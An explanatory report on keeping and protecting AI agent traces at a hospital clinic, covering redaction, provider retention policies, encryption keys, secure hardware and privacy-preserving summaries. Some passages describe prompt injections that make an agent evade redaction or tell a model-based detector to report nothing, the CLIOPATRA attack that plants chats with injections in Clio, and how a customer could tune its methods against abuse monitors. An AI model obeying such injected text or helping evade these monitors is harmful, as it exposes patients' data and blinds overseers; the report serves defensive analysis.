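Rephrasing took nearly two seconds per prompt for a small gain. Rephrased text is also poor evidence, because the investigator no longer sees the agent's own words and the rephrasing model sometimes invented details. The random changes affected only about 1.8% of eligible words, so they seldom altered identifying words.

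No method of editing the text worked on indirect descriptions. In a test on 20 of them, a model judged that 19 still identified the person or organisation after redaction, and all 20 did after rephrasing. The model had also judged that 19 of the unedited texts were identifying, so redaction made no measurable difference. Yet the combination in the table's last row leaked none of these descriptions by the strictest count, which includes only details that survive word for word. A supplier could truthfully advertise zero leaks by that count while the text still identified people.

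In April, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for Privacy Filter, a free redaction model small enough to run on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

| Text in the test | Share of personal details found |
|---|---|
| General benchmark, with labels corrected by OpenAI | 98.1% |
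| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% |
| The same, after training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples | 96.0% |
| Short sentences that first state the type of detail | 86.3% |
| The detail alone, with no surrounding words | 58.4% |

The last row matters for agent logs because a tool argument may contain a bare phone number. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed words such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone. It also found only 67% of details with numbers spelled out as words, and a prompt injection could tell an agent to write them that way.

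Small error rates add up over a long trace. If a trace contains 20 identifiers and the tool misses each one independently, the chance that it removes them all is

0.981²⁰ ≈ 68% at the benchmark rate

0.795²⁰ ≈ 1% at the rate for medical and legal questions

A hospital that used the tool without training it further should therefore expect nearly every long trace to still contain at least one identifier. OpenAI warns against treating the tool's output as anonymous, and recommends that organisations test it on their own text and keep human review for medical uses.

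Nothing in the log marks a name that redaction missed, so the clinic has to look for misses by planting invented patients in test sessions and having someone compare a sample of redacted traces with the originals while those are still in the buffer.

### Checking before redacting

Redaction can also destroy the evidence the log is meant to preserve. Proteus treats a whole web address as one identifier and replaces it with a code of fixed length. For the request that ended in "hale-oncology", the code would hide the patient's name, the department, the outsider's website and even the length of the address. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context auditors need, and that Privacy Filter may mistake harmless hashes for passwords. If the clinic ran Privacy Filter after adding codes or digests, the filter might delete those too.

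The clinic should therefore run its detectors on the original text and store their results before redacting the text. It should record the destination of a web request in a separate field before replacing the rest of the address.

The form of the replacement determines what an investigator can still work out.

| Replacement for "Tom Hale" | What an investigator can link | What a thief can link |
|---|---|---|
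| [NAME] | Nothing | Nothing |
| [NAME 1], numbered afresh in each session | Mentions within one session | The same |
| A keyed hash | All sessions with that name | The same |
| A keyed hash, encrypted with daily keys | Sessions in the period released | Nothing without the keys |

Numbered labels are enough to detect many leaks. If [NAME 1] appears in a patient record at 09:14:08 and again in an outgoing web address at 09:14:19, an investigator can see that the agent sent a patient's name outside the hospital. LLM-Redactor uses such labels and keeps the list of real names only in memory, until it has restored them in the model's reply. The clinic needs keyed hashes only to detect patterns across several sessions.

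No replacement works well for a leak through the agent's choices, because careful redaction would remove the secret that the investigator needs to compare with the choice. The clinic could instead make that comparison during the session and store only whether the choice matched a fact in the patient record. One match may be a coincidence, so the clinic would have to count matches over many sessions and compare the total with results from tests in which the agent has not seen the record.

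## Deciding who holds the records and who may read them

Codes and redaction protect the hospital's own log. But the company that provides the AI model also receives the agent's prompts, including the emails and patient records the agent has read. The hospital therefore has to decide whether that company may keep a copy, and who may read each copy.

### Four ways to hold the content

In all four arrangements below, the provider's software can check each request as it arrives. They differ in what happens to the text afterwards.

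| Arrangement | Who can read the text | Who receives flags | Who can investigate | Who can hide abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps it | The provider's reviewers | The provider | The provider | The provider, if its own staff or models are at fault |
| Nobody keeps it | Nobody | The provider, about single requests | Nobody, beyond the flag itself | Anyone whose requests look harmless one at a time |
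| The customer keeps it and the provider's software scans it | The customer's staff | The customer in detail, the provider in outline | The customer | The customer, or anyone who controls its storage |
| The provider stores it under a customer-managed key | The customer's staff, and the provider's software while it has access to the key | The customer in detail, the provider in outline | The customer | The customer, by withdrawing the key |

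If the provider keeps the content, its reviewer can investigate a flag about the address ending in "hale-oncology" by reading the email that caused it. The reviewer can also look for the same email in other customers' sessions, which no hospital could do. But the provider's copy gives thieves, curious employees and courts another place to find Tom Hale's diagnosis. The provider also controls the evidence of its own mistakes. Outside investigators could study the attack on Hugging Face in detail because OpenAI let them see its records.

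If nobody keeps the content, there is no copy for anyone to steal or demand. The hospital may still have its own traces, but the provider can't consult them. An agent's request usually repeats much of the session so far, so checking one request can cover several steps. The provider mainly loses the ability to compare sessions.

The third arrangement gives the evidence to people who know the clinic. They know that Dana Reyes doesn't work at night, and that the pharmacist has good reason to ask about lethal doses. But if the clinic's management is responsible for the abuse, this arrangement leaves them in control of the evidence.

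### What a customer-managed key prevents

A customer-managed key is an encryption key controlled by the customer, not by the company that stores or processes the data. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how the company's general version works:

1. The hospital creates a master key in its own key service. OpenAI never sees this key.
2. OpenAI's software creates a second key, the data key, and encrypts the hospital's text with it.
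3. The hospital's key service encrypts the data key. OpenAI stores the result next to the encrypted text.
4. To read the text, OpenAI's software asks the hospital's key service to decrypt the data key, then holds that key in memory.

A thief who copies only OpenAI's disks can't read anything. OpenAI's software can read the text while the hospital permits it, because it has to read the text to scan it. The encryption key alone therefore doesn't stop an employee who can change or misuse that software. Running the software in a trusted execution environment is one way to address this.

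The key service's log is also a poor record of who read what. OpenAI tells customers to expect fewer key requests than messages, because its software reuses the data keys it has in memory. The FAQ gives the time between data key changes as 24 hours in one answer and about an hour in another. If one key covered all the clinic's sessions in that time, a single entry in the hospital's key log could represent access to all 200 of the day's sessions or to about 25.

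The hospital can revoke its master key, after which OpenAI's software normally loses access within an hour. Nobody can recover the stored text without that key. Revocation is useful if the hospital stops trusting the provider, but it also gives an abusive customer a quick way to destroy evidence.

### The dispute in 2026

The disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI began with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which took effect on 9 June. The rule covered Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. It also applied when businesses used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

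Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. Anthropic still considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to detect such attacks without giving up ZDR. The customer would store the content, or OpenAI would store it encrypted with the customer's key. Automated systems would look for patterns across sessions. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI would receive the category and severity of an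 alert, while the customer would receive the full alert and could choose to share the content.

OpenAI criticised providers that required customers to let them keep sensitive content, though it didn't name Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the *Wall Street Journal* interpreted the preview of Private Safety Processing as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

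On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the content in their own cloud storage with their own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already developing such a system, and Anthropic attributes the design to discussions with more than 100 customers, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI.

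OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were more similar than the dispute suggested. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for customers who build software on its models, and those logs may include prompts and responses. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's rule did not apply to its less capable models.

Both companies also accepted gaps in detection. Anthropic temporarily offered ZDR on models for which it had called retention essential. OpenAI had relied on checks of single interactions for ZDR customers, though it acknowledged that such checks miss some serious risks. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the companies disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to its alerts. He says Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a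 case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

### What was available by late November

OpenAI began a phased release of PSP on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. By 23 November, OpenAI's developer documentation referred readers to an appendix of the promised technical white paper, so the paper evidently exists. PSP was still not a standard setting. Customers needed approval for zero data retention (ZDR) and had to set up their own storage.

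Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta, also on 23 November, to customers it deemed eligible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that EFS was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's service still to come. So neither system had reached general use.

The systems also differ in how much they store. EFS still requires prompts and responses to be stored for 30 days, according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. PSP is more selective, according to Convective. It encrypts an interaction's text and writes it to the customer's storage for 30 days only if a classifier refers the interaction for further checks or a sampling rule selects it. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copies.

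On the exposure measure used earlier, 30 days of the clinic's full sessions score 120,000. That is 11 times the score of a log with a 24-hour buffer, so EFS would undo the hospital's effort to record less. If PSP stored 2% of sessions in full, its records would score 2,400. But if the first steps of an attack looked harmless and the sample missed them, PSP might have too little to compare.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that EFS offers "complete privacy", equivalent to ZDR. That is true only of privacy from Anthropic, and only if the system works as described. EFS keeps the 30-day copy that ZDR eliminates, but the hospital holds it instead of the provider. A hospital clerk could read that copy, a thief could steal it, or a court could demand it.

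The hospital may not need either system. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed only six models, three versions each of Mythos and Fable. An agent that moves appointments can probably use a less capable model under ordinary ZDR. The hospital would have to run the agent in a separate workspace, because Anthropic doesn't allow ZDR in any workspace that can use those six models.

A ZDR contract with OpenAI has exceptions too. A service it offers for building agents, listed in its documentation as "/v1/agents", isn't eligible. That service stores the agent's working data until the customer deletes it, and abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. The clinic could avoid this by building its agent on an eligible service, but any outside tool the agent uses would still have its own retention policy.

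### What outsiders have checked

Almost everything known about the two systems comes from the companies or from customers who helped to design them. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the beta, but doesn't say what they found. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how many attacks either system catches, how many harmless sessions it flags, or whether the provider's staff really can't reach the content. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that the difficulty is verification.

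The hospital can check part of this itself. It can look at which records arrive in its storage, whether they are deleted on time, and whether an alert contains any patient's words. It can compare the storage service's access log with the scans it expects. It could also ask the provider for a harmless test pattern that should trigger an alert. These checks would not show whether the provider has deleted its temporary copies. The hospital would need an outside auditor or technical proof to confirm that.

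The Russian technology site iXBT reported on 28 November that OpenAI was running a closed trial of Private Inference with a small group of companies. Private Inference is meant to protect prompts and responses while the model is processing them, as well as in storage.

### When the customer is the abuser

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield Data, qualifies for one of these systems and uses agents to break into a pharmacy chain. A provider that kept the content could read the sessions, close the account and warn the chain. A provider that received only an alert might learn that Larkfield was probably carrying out a cyberattack, but not who the target was.

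Larkfield learns more than the provider does. According to Abdullahi, each EFS report, called a Safety Case, gives the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Larkfield's staff could look up which sessions the detector had flagged, then change their methods until the reports stopped. The companies don't explain in their announcements how they would prevent this.

OpenAI says it can still use the alert to decide on enforcement, which could mean suspending Larkfield without reading anything. It can also move a customer to "Safety Retention" if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so Larkfield would know to stop or use another account.

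Larkfield could also delete or alter the records in its own storage. PSP's rules forbid early deletion, and OpenAI's index should make a missing record detectable. To detect an altered record, the provider would also need a digest of the original. It could not recover the missing text from the index or a digest.

Providers reduce the risk by offering these systems only to businesses they approve. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form, filling it in doesn't guarantee access. Approval is a reasonable defence against a newly invented company, but it does little to stop an established one whose managers decide to break the law.

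### When someone steals an account

If a thief steals the key that the clinic's software uses to reach the model, the thief's requests will appear to come from the clinic, and each may look ordinary. Anthropic cites stolen credentials as one of its reasons for analysing activity over time.

In this case it makes sense to alert the customer. The provider sees only unusual activity, while the hospital can ask Dana Reyes whether she was working at three in the morning. It can then cancel the key and use its own log to find out which patients to warn.

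Alerting the customer doesn't work if the thief also controls the hospital's cloud account. The thief could delete the alert and the evidence, and read 30 days of stored conversations. The hospital should therefore send alerts to a separate system and give no storage rights to the people and programs that run the agent. Customers can also retrieve Safety Cases through an API, so the agent's key shouldn't give access to them.

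Speed matters too, because if the thief copied 900 patient records in an hour, a scan the next morning would explain the theft but come too late to stop it. Metz reports that Anthropic's software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, which leaves unclear how often they happen and how much history each one covers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* had already pointed out in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period its software analyses.

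Separate storage could also hide someone who steals keys from 50 hospitals and uses each only a little. A provider with all the content could notice the same instructions in every account. If each hospital holds its own records, the provider might have only alerts and metadata to connect the accounts, and a lightly used account may never produce an alert. Anthropic says EFS works across accounts but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

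### When the provider can't inspect a false flag

A pharmacist at the hospital asks the agent several questions about lethal doses, and the provider receives an alert about a possible poisoning. If the provider held the content, a reviewer could clear the pharmacist in ten minutes. Without it, the provider has to ask the hospital.

The hospital replies that the questions were routine safety checks. Its answer is useful if the suspect is an employee, because the hospital has no interest in protecting a poisoner. It's much less useful if the organisation itself is the suspect, because Larkfield would give the same answer.

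The provider can't solve this by suspending everyone it flags, because most flags are false and the suspensions would interrupt many honest customers. But waiting for an explanation each time would give a real attacker more time.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how PSP would handle false positives. Customers can investigate with their own records and share content if they want to appeal. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that works on these systems, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges.

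Digests could make such an appeal more convincing. If the provider had kept a keyed digest of each interaction, the hospital could send only the pharmacist's flagged session, and the provider could confirm that nobody had edited it. The provider would also need a list of the account's other sessions, without their text, to check whether the hospital had left out a related one. If the hospital can't lawfully share the session with the provider, an independent reviewer could read it instead.

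The hospital needs someone to review flagged sessions. If a detector flagged 1% of the clinic's 6,000 monthly sessions, and each flag took ten minutes to review, the work would take ten hours a month. The hospital should also give each agent its own key and ask the provider to suspend only the key concerned. Otherwise a mistake about one pharmacist could stop appointments in every clinic.

### People with consumer accounts

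These offers are for businesses. Axios reports that PSP doesn't cover the Free, Plus, Go or Pro versions of ChatGPT. EFS doesn't give consumers their own storage. Anthropic's June rule didn't change its consumer plans, because the company already kept consumers' conversations.

The business arrangement wouldn't transfer easily to consumers. A company can have its security team check on an employee, but someone with a personal account would be both the suspect and the person holding the evidence. Most people also have nobody to watch for alerts about a stolen account. A provider could still offer consumers shorter retention, limits on who reads their conversations, and a record of each time someone does.

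The gap affects the hospital too, because its ZDR contract doesn't apply if Dana Reyes pastes Ruth Hale's email into her personal ChatGPT account to draft a reply. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving staff an approved tool that does the job well enough.

### Controls on the people who read

Some people will need to read part of the content, whoever holds it. Anthropic has published the rules it says it follows for content retained under its June policy. Under these rules, no staff can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after an automated flag, and they cannot alter or suppress the log that records each access. The company deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

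These rules are sensible but leave some questions open. The words "for example" allow reasons other than a flag. *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum with an exception for safety investigations, but gives no final date for deletion. Eligible organisations can check on the provider by getting logs of access to their data, but the patients in those conversations don't receive these logs.

The hospital can apply similar rules to its own log and record each time someone reads it. The invented entry below concerns session 8831, in which the agent put the Hales' postcode into a timetable search.

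| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reader | Security analyst 14 |
| Time | 10:42, the same day |
| Reason | Flag 412, postcode in an outgoing web address |
| Approved by | Privacy officer 3 |
| Parts opened | Full web address, clerk's prompt |
| Parts not opened | Mailbox result, patient record, calendar, model's reasoning |
| Finding | Genuine timetable search, no attack |
| Delete text by | 24 hours after the session |

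The system should check the reason for a request before it releases any text. A curious employee can write "investigating a flag" in a box, but can't easily produce a flag number that matches the session. Someone other than the requester should approve access, and only to the fields needed. The analyst doesn't need to see Tom Hale's diagnosis to understand this flag.

In urgent cases, the hospital could let an analyst read the records first and get approval within a day. It should count how often this happens, because if analysts use the exception every week, it has become their normal way to get access.

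### Making the access log hard to change

An access log is useful only if the readers can't edit it. The hospital can connect its entries with digests:

link for this entry = digest(link for the previous entry, this entry)

If someone later changes entry 40, its link and the links after it no longer match. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the links. The hospital should therefore send the latest link each day to someone outside the security team, who can't prevent changes but can detect them later by comparing the link with the log.

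The links don't reveal reads that are missing from the access log. For example, an administrator might copy the stored files directly instead of using the approved route. The hospital can look for such reads by comparing the access log with the storage service's own record of opened files.

Someone also has to check the reasons. Suppose an auditor examines a random 10% of readings and always recognises an improper one. The chance of catching an employee who makes n improper readings is

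1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that random checks catch a reader is 10% after one improper reading, 65% after ten and 99.5% after 50. They would very probably have caught someone like the Ring employee who watched thousands of recordings, but would usually miss a clerk who looked up one neighbour. To catch the clerk, the hospital could have software compare the reader's address and surname with those of the patients in the trace, and ask for a second approval when they match.

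The access log should outlast the traces. Otherwise Tom Hale couldn't find out in June who had read his trace in March. The log can serve this purpose without including diagnoses or email text, but it can still reveal which employees the hospital has investigated, so access to it should also be restricted.

### Notice, appeal and deletion

The hospital should tell employees in advance that it keeps traces and on what grounds someone may read them. If an investigation leads to action against Dana Reyes, she should be able to see the relevant evidence and have someone other than the original reviewer reconsider the decision. If a false flag has locked her out of the appointment system, that second review has to happen within hours.

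Telling a suspect immediately could ruin an investigation. The hospital can delay the notice while there is a specific risk that someone will destroy evidence, but it should set a maximum delay, such as 30 days, and require a second person to approve any extension. That reason for delay doesn't normally apply to Tom Hale or Joy Okafor, who only appear in the trace.

A flag shouldn't suspend deletion indefinitely. The system should return a cleared session to its normal deletion schedule at once. If a case remains open, a named person should have to renew the hold every month. The reviewer's notes and screenshots need the same deletion deadline as the trace, or they will preserve its contents after it is deleted.

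### Letting people see who read their data

*Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2023) proposes a stronger form of notice for software that analyses employees. Under "inverse transparency", people can see every use of their data. The idea comes from the writer David Brin, who suggested that people under surveillance should be able to watch those who watch them.

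In this design, a monitor records each use of the data, a safekeeper verifies and stores these records, and a display shows them to the person whose data was used. Dana Reyes might learn that a security analyst opened her session because of an outgoing postcode, and that her manager asked for a month of session times. She could then challenge the manager's request, perhaps through a works council. Zieglmeier and Pretschner also hope that people will misuse data less if they know their actions are visible.

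They tested the idea in two studies with students. In the first, small teams built analysis tools on this principle and considered it practical. The teams had to change how they built the tools, but the main functions still worked. In the second, participants spent three months in a simulated software company, and all said they would want the system in their workplace. These results show that the idea is feasible and that people may like it, but not that it deters misuse. The students also did not depend on the simulated company for their living.

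Zieglmeier and Pretschner see inverse transparency as an alternative to blocking many uses of data in advance, except for health data, which they think will always need preventive limits. They also warn that visibility alone can't protect employees from a more powerful employer. For the clinic, the display would therefore add to the restrictions on reading but could not replace them.

A trace is also harder to display than the employee data they had in mind. Their concept assigns each piece of data to an owner, but Ruth Hale's email concerns both her and her father, and session 8831 contains six people. If the clinic notified everyone in a session when an analyst opened it, 60 flagged sessions of that size could produce 360 notices a month. A notice could itself reveal private information if it went to an old address or another member of the household saw it.

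The clinic could instead let people ask for their entries or log in to the patient website to see them. It could find Tom Hale's entries through the code for his patient number. In line with the *Pankki S* judgment, each entry could state the date, the reason and the reader's role without naming the reader. If Hale suspected that the reader was his neighbour, the hospital's auditor could check the name for him.

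## Analysing records that nobody reads

Rules about who may open a trace work only if people follow them. Other safeguards let software search the traces while keeping the text from people. Secure hardware hides the text from whoever runs the machine. Aggregate analysis releases only patterns that many sessions share. Cryptography can keep the text encrypted until an account meets a set condition, or let a computer process the text without decrypting it.

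### A detector inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that it separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. A model provider could use one to search the hospital's traces without letting its own engineers see them:

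1. The server's processor loads the detector into memory that it encrypts with a key the rest of the machine never holds.
2. The processor computes a digest of the loaded software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is a remote attestation.
3. The hospital's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the detector it has approved. If they match, it sends the key to the traces through a connection that ends inside the protected area.
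4. The detector decrypts and searches the traces, and sends out only a flag, such as "session 8831, possible data leak, low severity".
5. It deletes the text and the key.

A detector based on a large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips extend the protected area to the GPU and encrypt the link to the main processor. The customer then checks an attestation for each chip. In 2024, a benchmark of NVIDIA's earlier H100 chips found that most language-model requests took less than 10% longer with this protection on.

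Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, already use similar ideas to answer AI requests. They face the same problem of proving what a remote server does with private text, although they don't search it for abuse. An Apple device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, so outside researchers can inspect that software. Relays run by two other companies hide who sent the request. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if those companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that person's request to a compromised server.

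The clinic can't hide among other users in this way, because a service that scans the hospital's storage knows whose traces it is reading.

Tetali argues that such hardware can support safety checks while giving customers stronger assurance than a written policy, but he counts software updates among the difficulties. Every new version of the detector has a new measurement. The hospital can examine each version before approving it, which delays urgent fixes, or approve new versions automatically, in which case the provider could replace the detector with a program that copies the traces.

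### What the hardware can't guarantee

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists what a customer still has to trust, including AMD, its firmware, and the company that houses the server, which must not tamper with the running hardware. Attestation proves only which program the processor loaded, not that the program works correctly. If the detector is a language model, an attacker could use a prompt injection in an email to tell it to report nothing, and the attestation would still be valid.

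Researchers have also broken the hardware protection itself.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A circuit board costing under €50, and brief access to the server | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Equipment costing under $1,000, physical access and control of the server's software | Intel's attestation keys, and secrets from protected AMD memory |
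| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the server's software | Clues to the data, from how a protected program uses memory |
| Attack on AMD's Milan chips (2026) | Control of the server's software, including outdated firmware | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

The Battering RAM attack uses a board placed between the processor and the memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the board behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says that it leaves no trace and that maintenance staff and government agencies are among those who could carry it out.

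*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also undermines attestation. When server chips encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers used these repetitions to work out an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign false attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs on an unprotected GPU. In the clinic's case, an attacker could trick the hospital's key service into sending the key it holds to an ordinary computer.

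The manufacturers do not regard these physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. They suggest that customers accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

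Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with this protection. Each firmware version has its own attestation key, which the chip derives from a root secret. An attacker who obtains that secret can calculate the key for any version, and could therefore make a server with old firmware appear up to date. The hospital should therefore refuse attestations from that generation.

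Moving the detector into a TEE does not eliminate side-channel leaks, because TDXRay is a side-channel attack that works against TEEs. *TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's response that programmers can prevent the attack by following the company's guidance on side channels. The protection therefore depends on whether the detector's programmers follow that guidance.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. zabuqasem's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* summarises an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so an attacker could change how the program behaved without changing its attestation.

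Even with these weaknesses, a TEE greatly reduces the number of people who could read the traces. An engineer can no longer read them with just an administrator's password. The hospital gains most if the provider rents its servers from another company, because the provider's staff then have no physical access to them.

### Clio and summaries of many conversations

Sometimes an analyst needs to know what is happening across the service, not what happened in one session. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

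1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers. A standard method then sorts them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
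5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters into broader groups for analysts to explore.

Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right categories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, analysing the clinic's 6,000 monthly sessions would cost about $3, though agents' traces are usually longer than chats.

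Clio can reveal patterns that checks of single conversations miss. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found that they were working together. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The hospital could use it to learn that its detector keeps flagging the pharmacists' dose checks.

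To find abusers, however, Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections. Safety runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Some of those staff can also read flagged conversations. Clio's safety results therefore don't show that an analyst can catch abusers from anonymous summaries alone.

Errors are also harder to notice when nobody can read the originals. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions sometimes produced misleading categories. The researchers had tested their questions on public chats, where they could check the answers, but some worked less well on Claude users' chats.

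### An attack that plants conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal one person's illness. They attacked their own copy of the system, with 1,000 real chats and artificial medical chats as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom.

The attack exploits the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. The attacker also puts prompt injections in the planted chats to get the summarising model to include the illness.

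With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack extracted an illness for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's prompts, it produced an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was correct. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000.

Across all the models, Clio's final privacy check approved all 163 summaries from which the attacker had learned an illness, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. The checking model classed age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

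Anthropic considers the attack impractical. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that an attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations or what the study was about, and that staff review every summary before release. It also reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not allow for planted chats, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

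Random sampling makes the attack much harder on a large service. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, it will usually miss the target's conversation, however many others the attacker plants. A clinic that analysed every session would lose this protection, and an outsider could also plant text by sending 49 emails for the agent to read. The clinic should therefore treat summaries of its sessions as confidential and not assume they are anonymous.

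Numbers can leak information even without an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the report omits that category.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. A program achieves it by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use this definition, in which M is the program, x and x′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results:

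Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can't make any result much more likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a very small chance of exceeding that limit.

Suppose the hospital publishes how often its agent sent health information to the taxi company last month. The true count is 41 with Tom Hale's session and 40 without it. The hospital adds noise with ε = 1 and publishes 42. The chance of getting 42 is 17.0% if his session is in the data and 6.3% if it isn't. The first chance is about 2.7 times the second, which is e¹, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. The published figure is still useful, because the noise usually changes the count by two at most.

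The table shows the effect on someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Hale's session is in the data.

| ε | How much more likely one record can make a result | Highest the 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 17 | 24 million times | Over 99.99% |

Urania applies this to summaries of conversations. It groups similar conversations, adding noise when it chooses each group's centre and counts its members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and selects the most frequent ones. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so it can't copy a phrase from Ruth Hale's email.

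This protection removes a great deal of detail from the summaries. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics in an ordinary system's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The overlap was 91% without noise, 72% at their loosest privacy setting and 8% at their strictest. The total ε across all steps is about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest, so even the strictest gives a fairly weak worst-case guarantee.

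The guarantee is still useful against known attacks. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, which is weak privacy by most standards. With Claude models, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put the wrong illness in the summary.

Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) claims that its summaries won't contain private data even if the keywords do. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, because it only limits how much one conversation can affect the results. If 60 sessions mention Dr Amin's sick leave, a summary could still include it.

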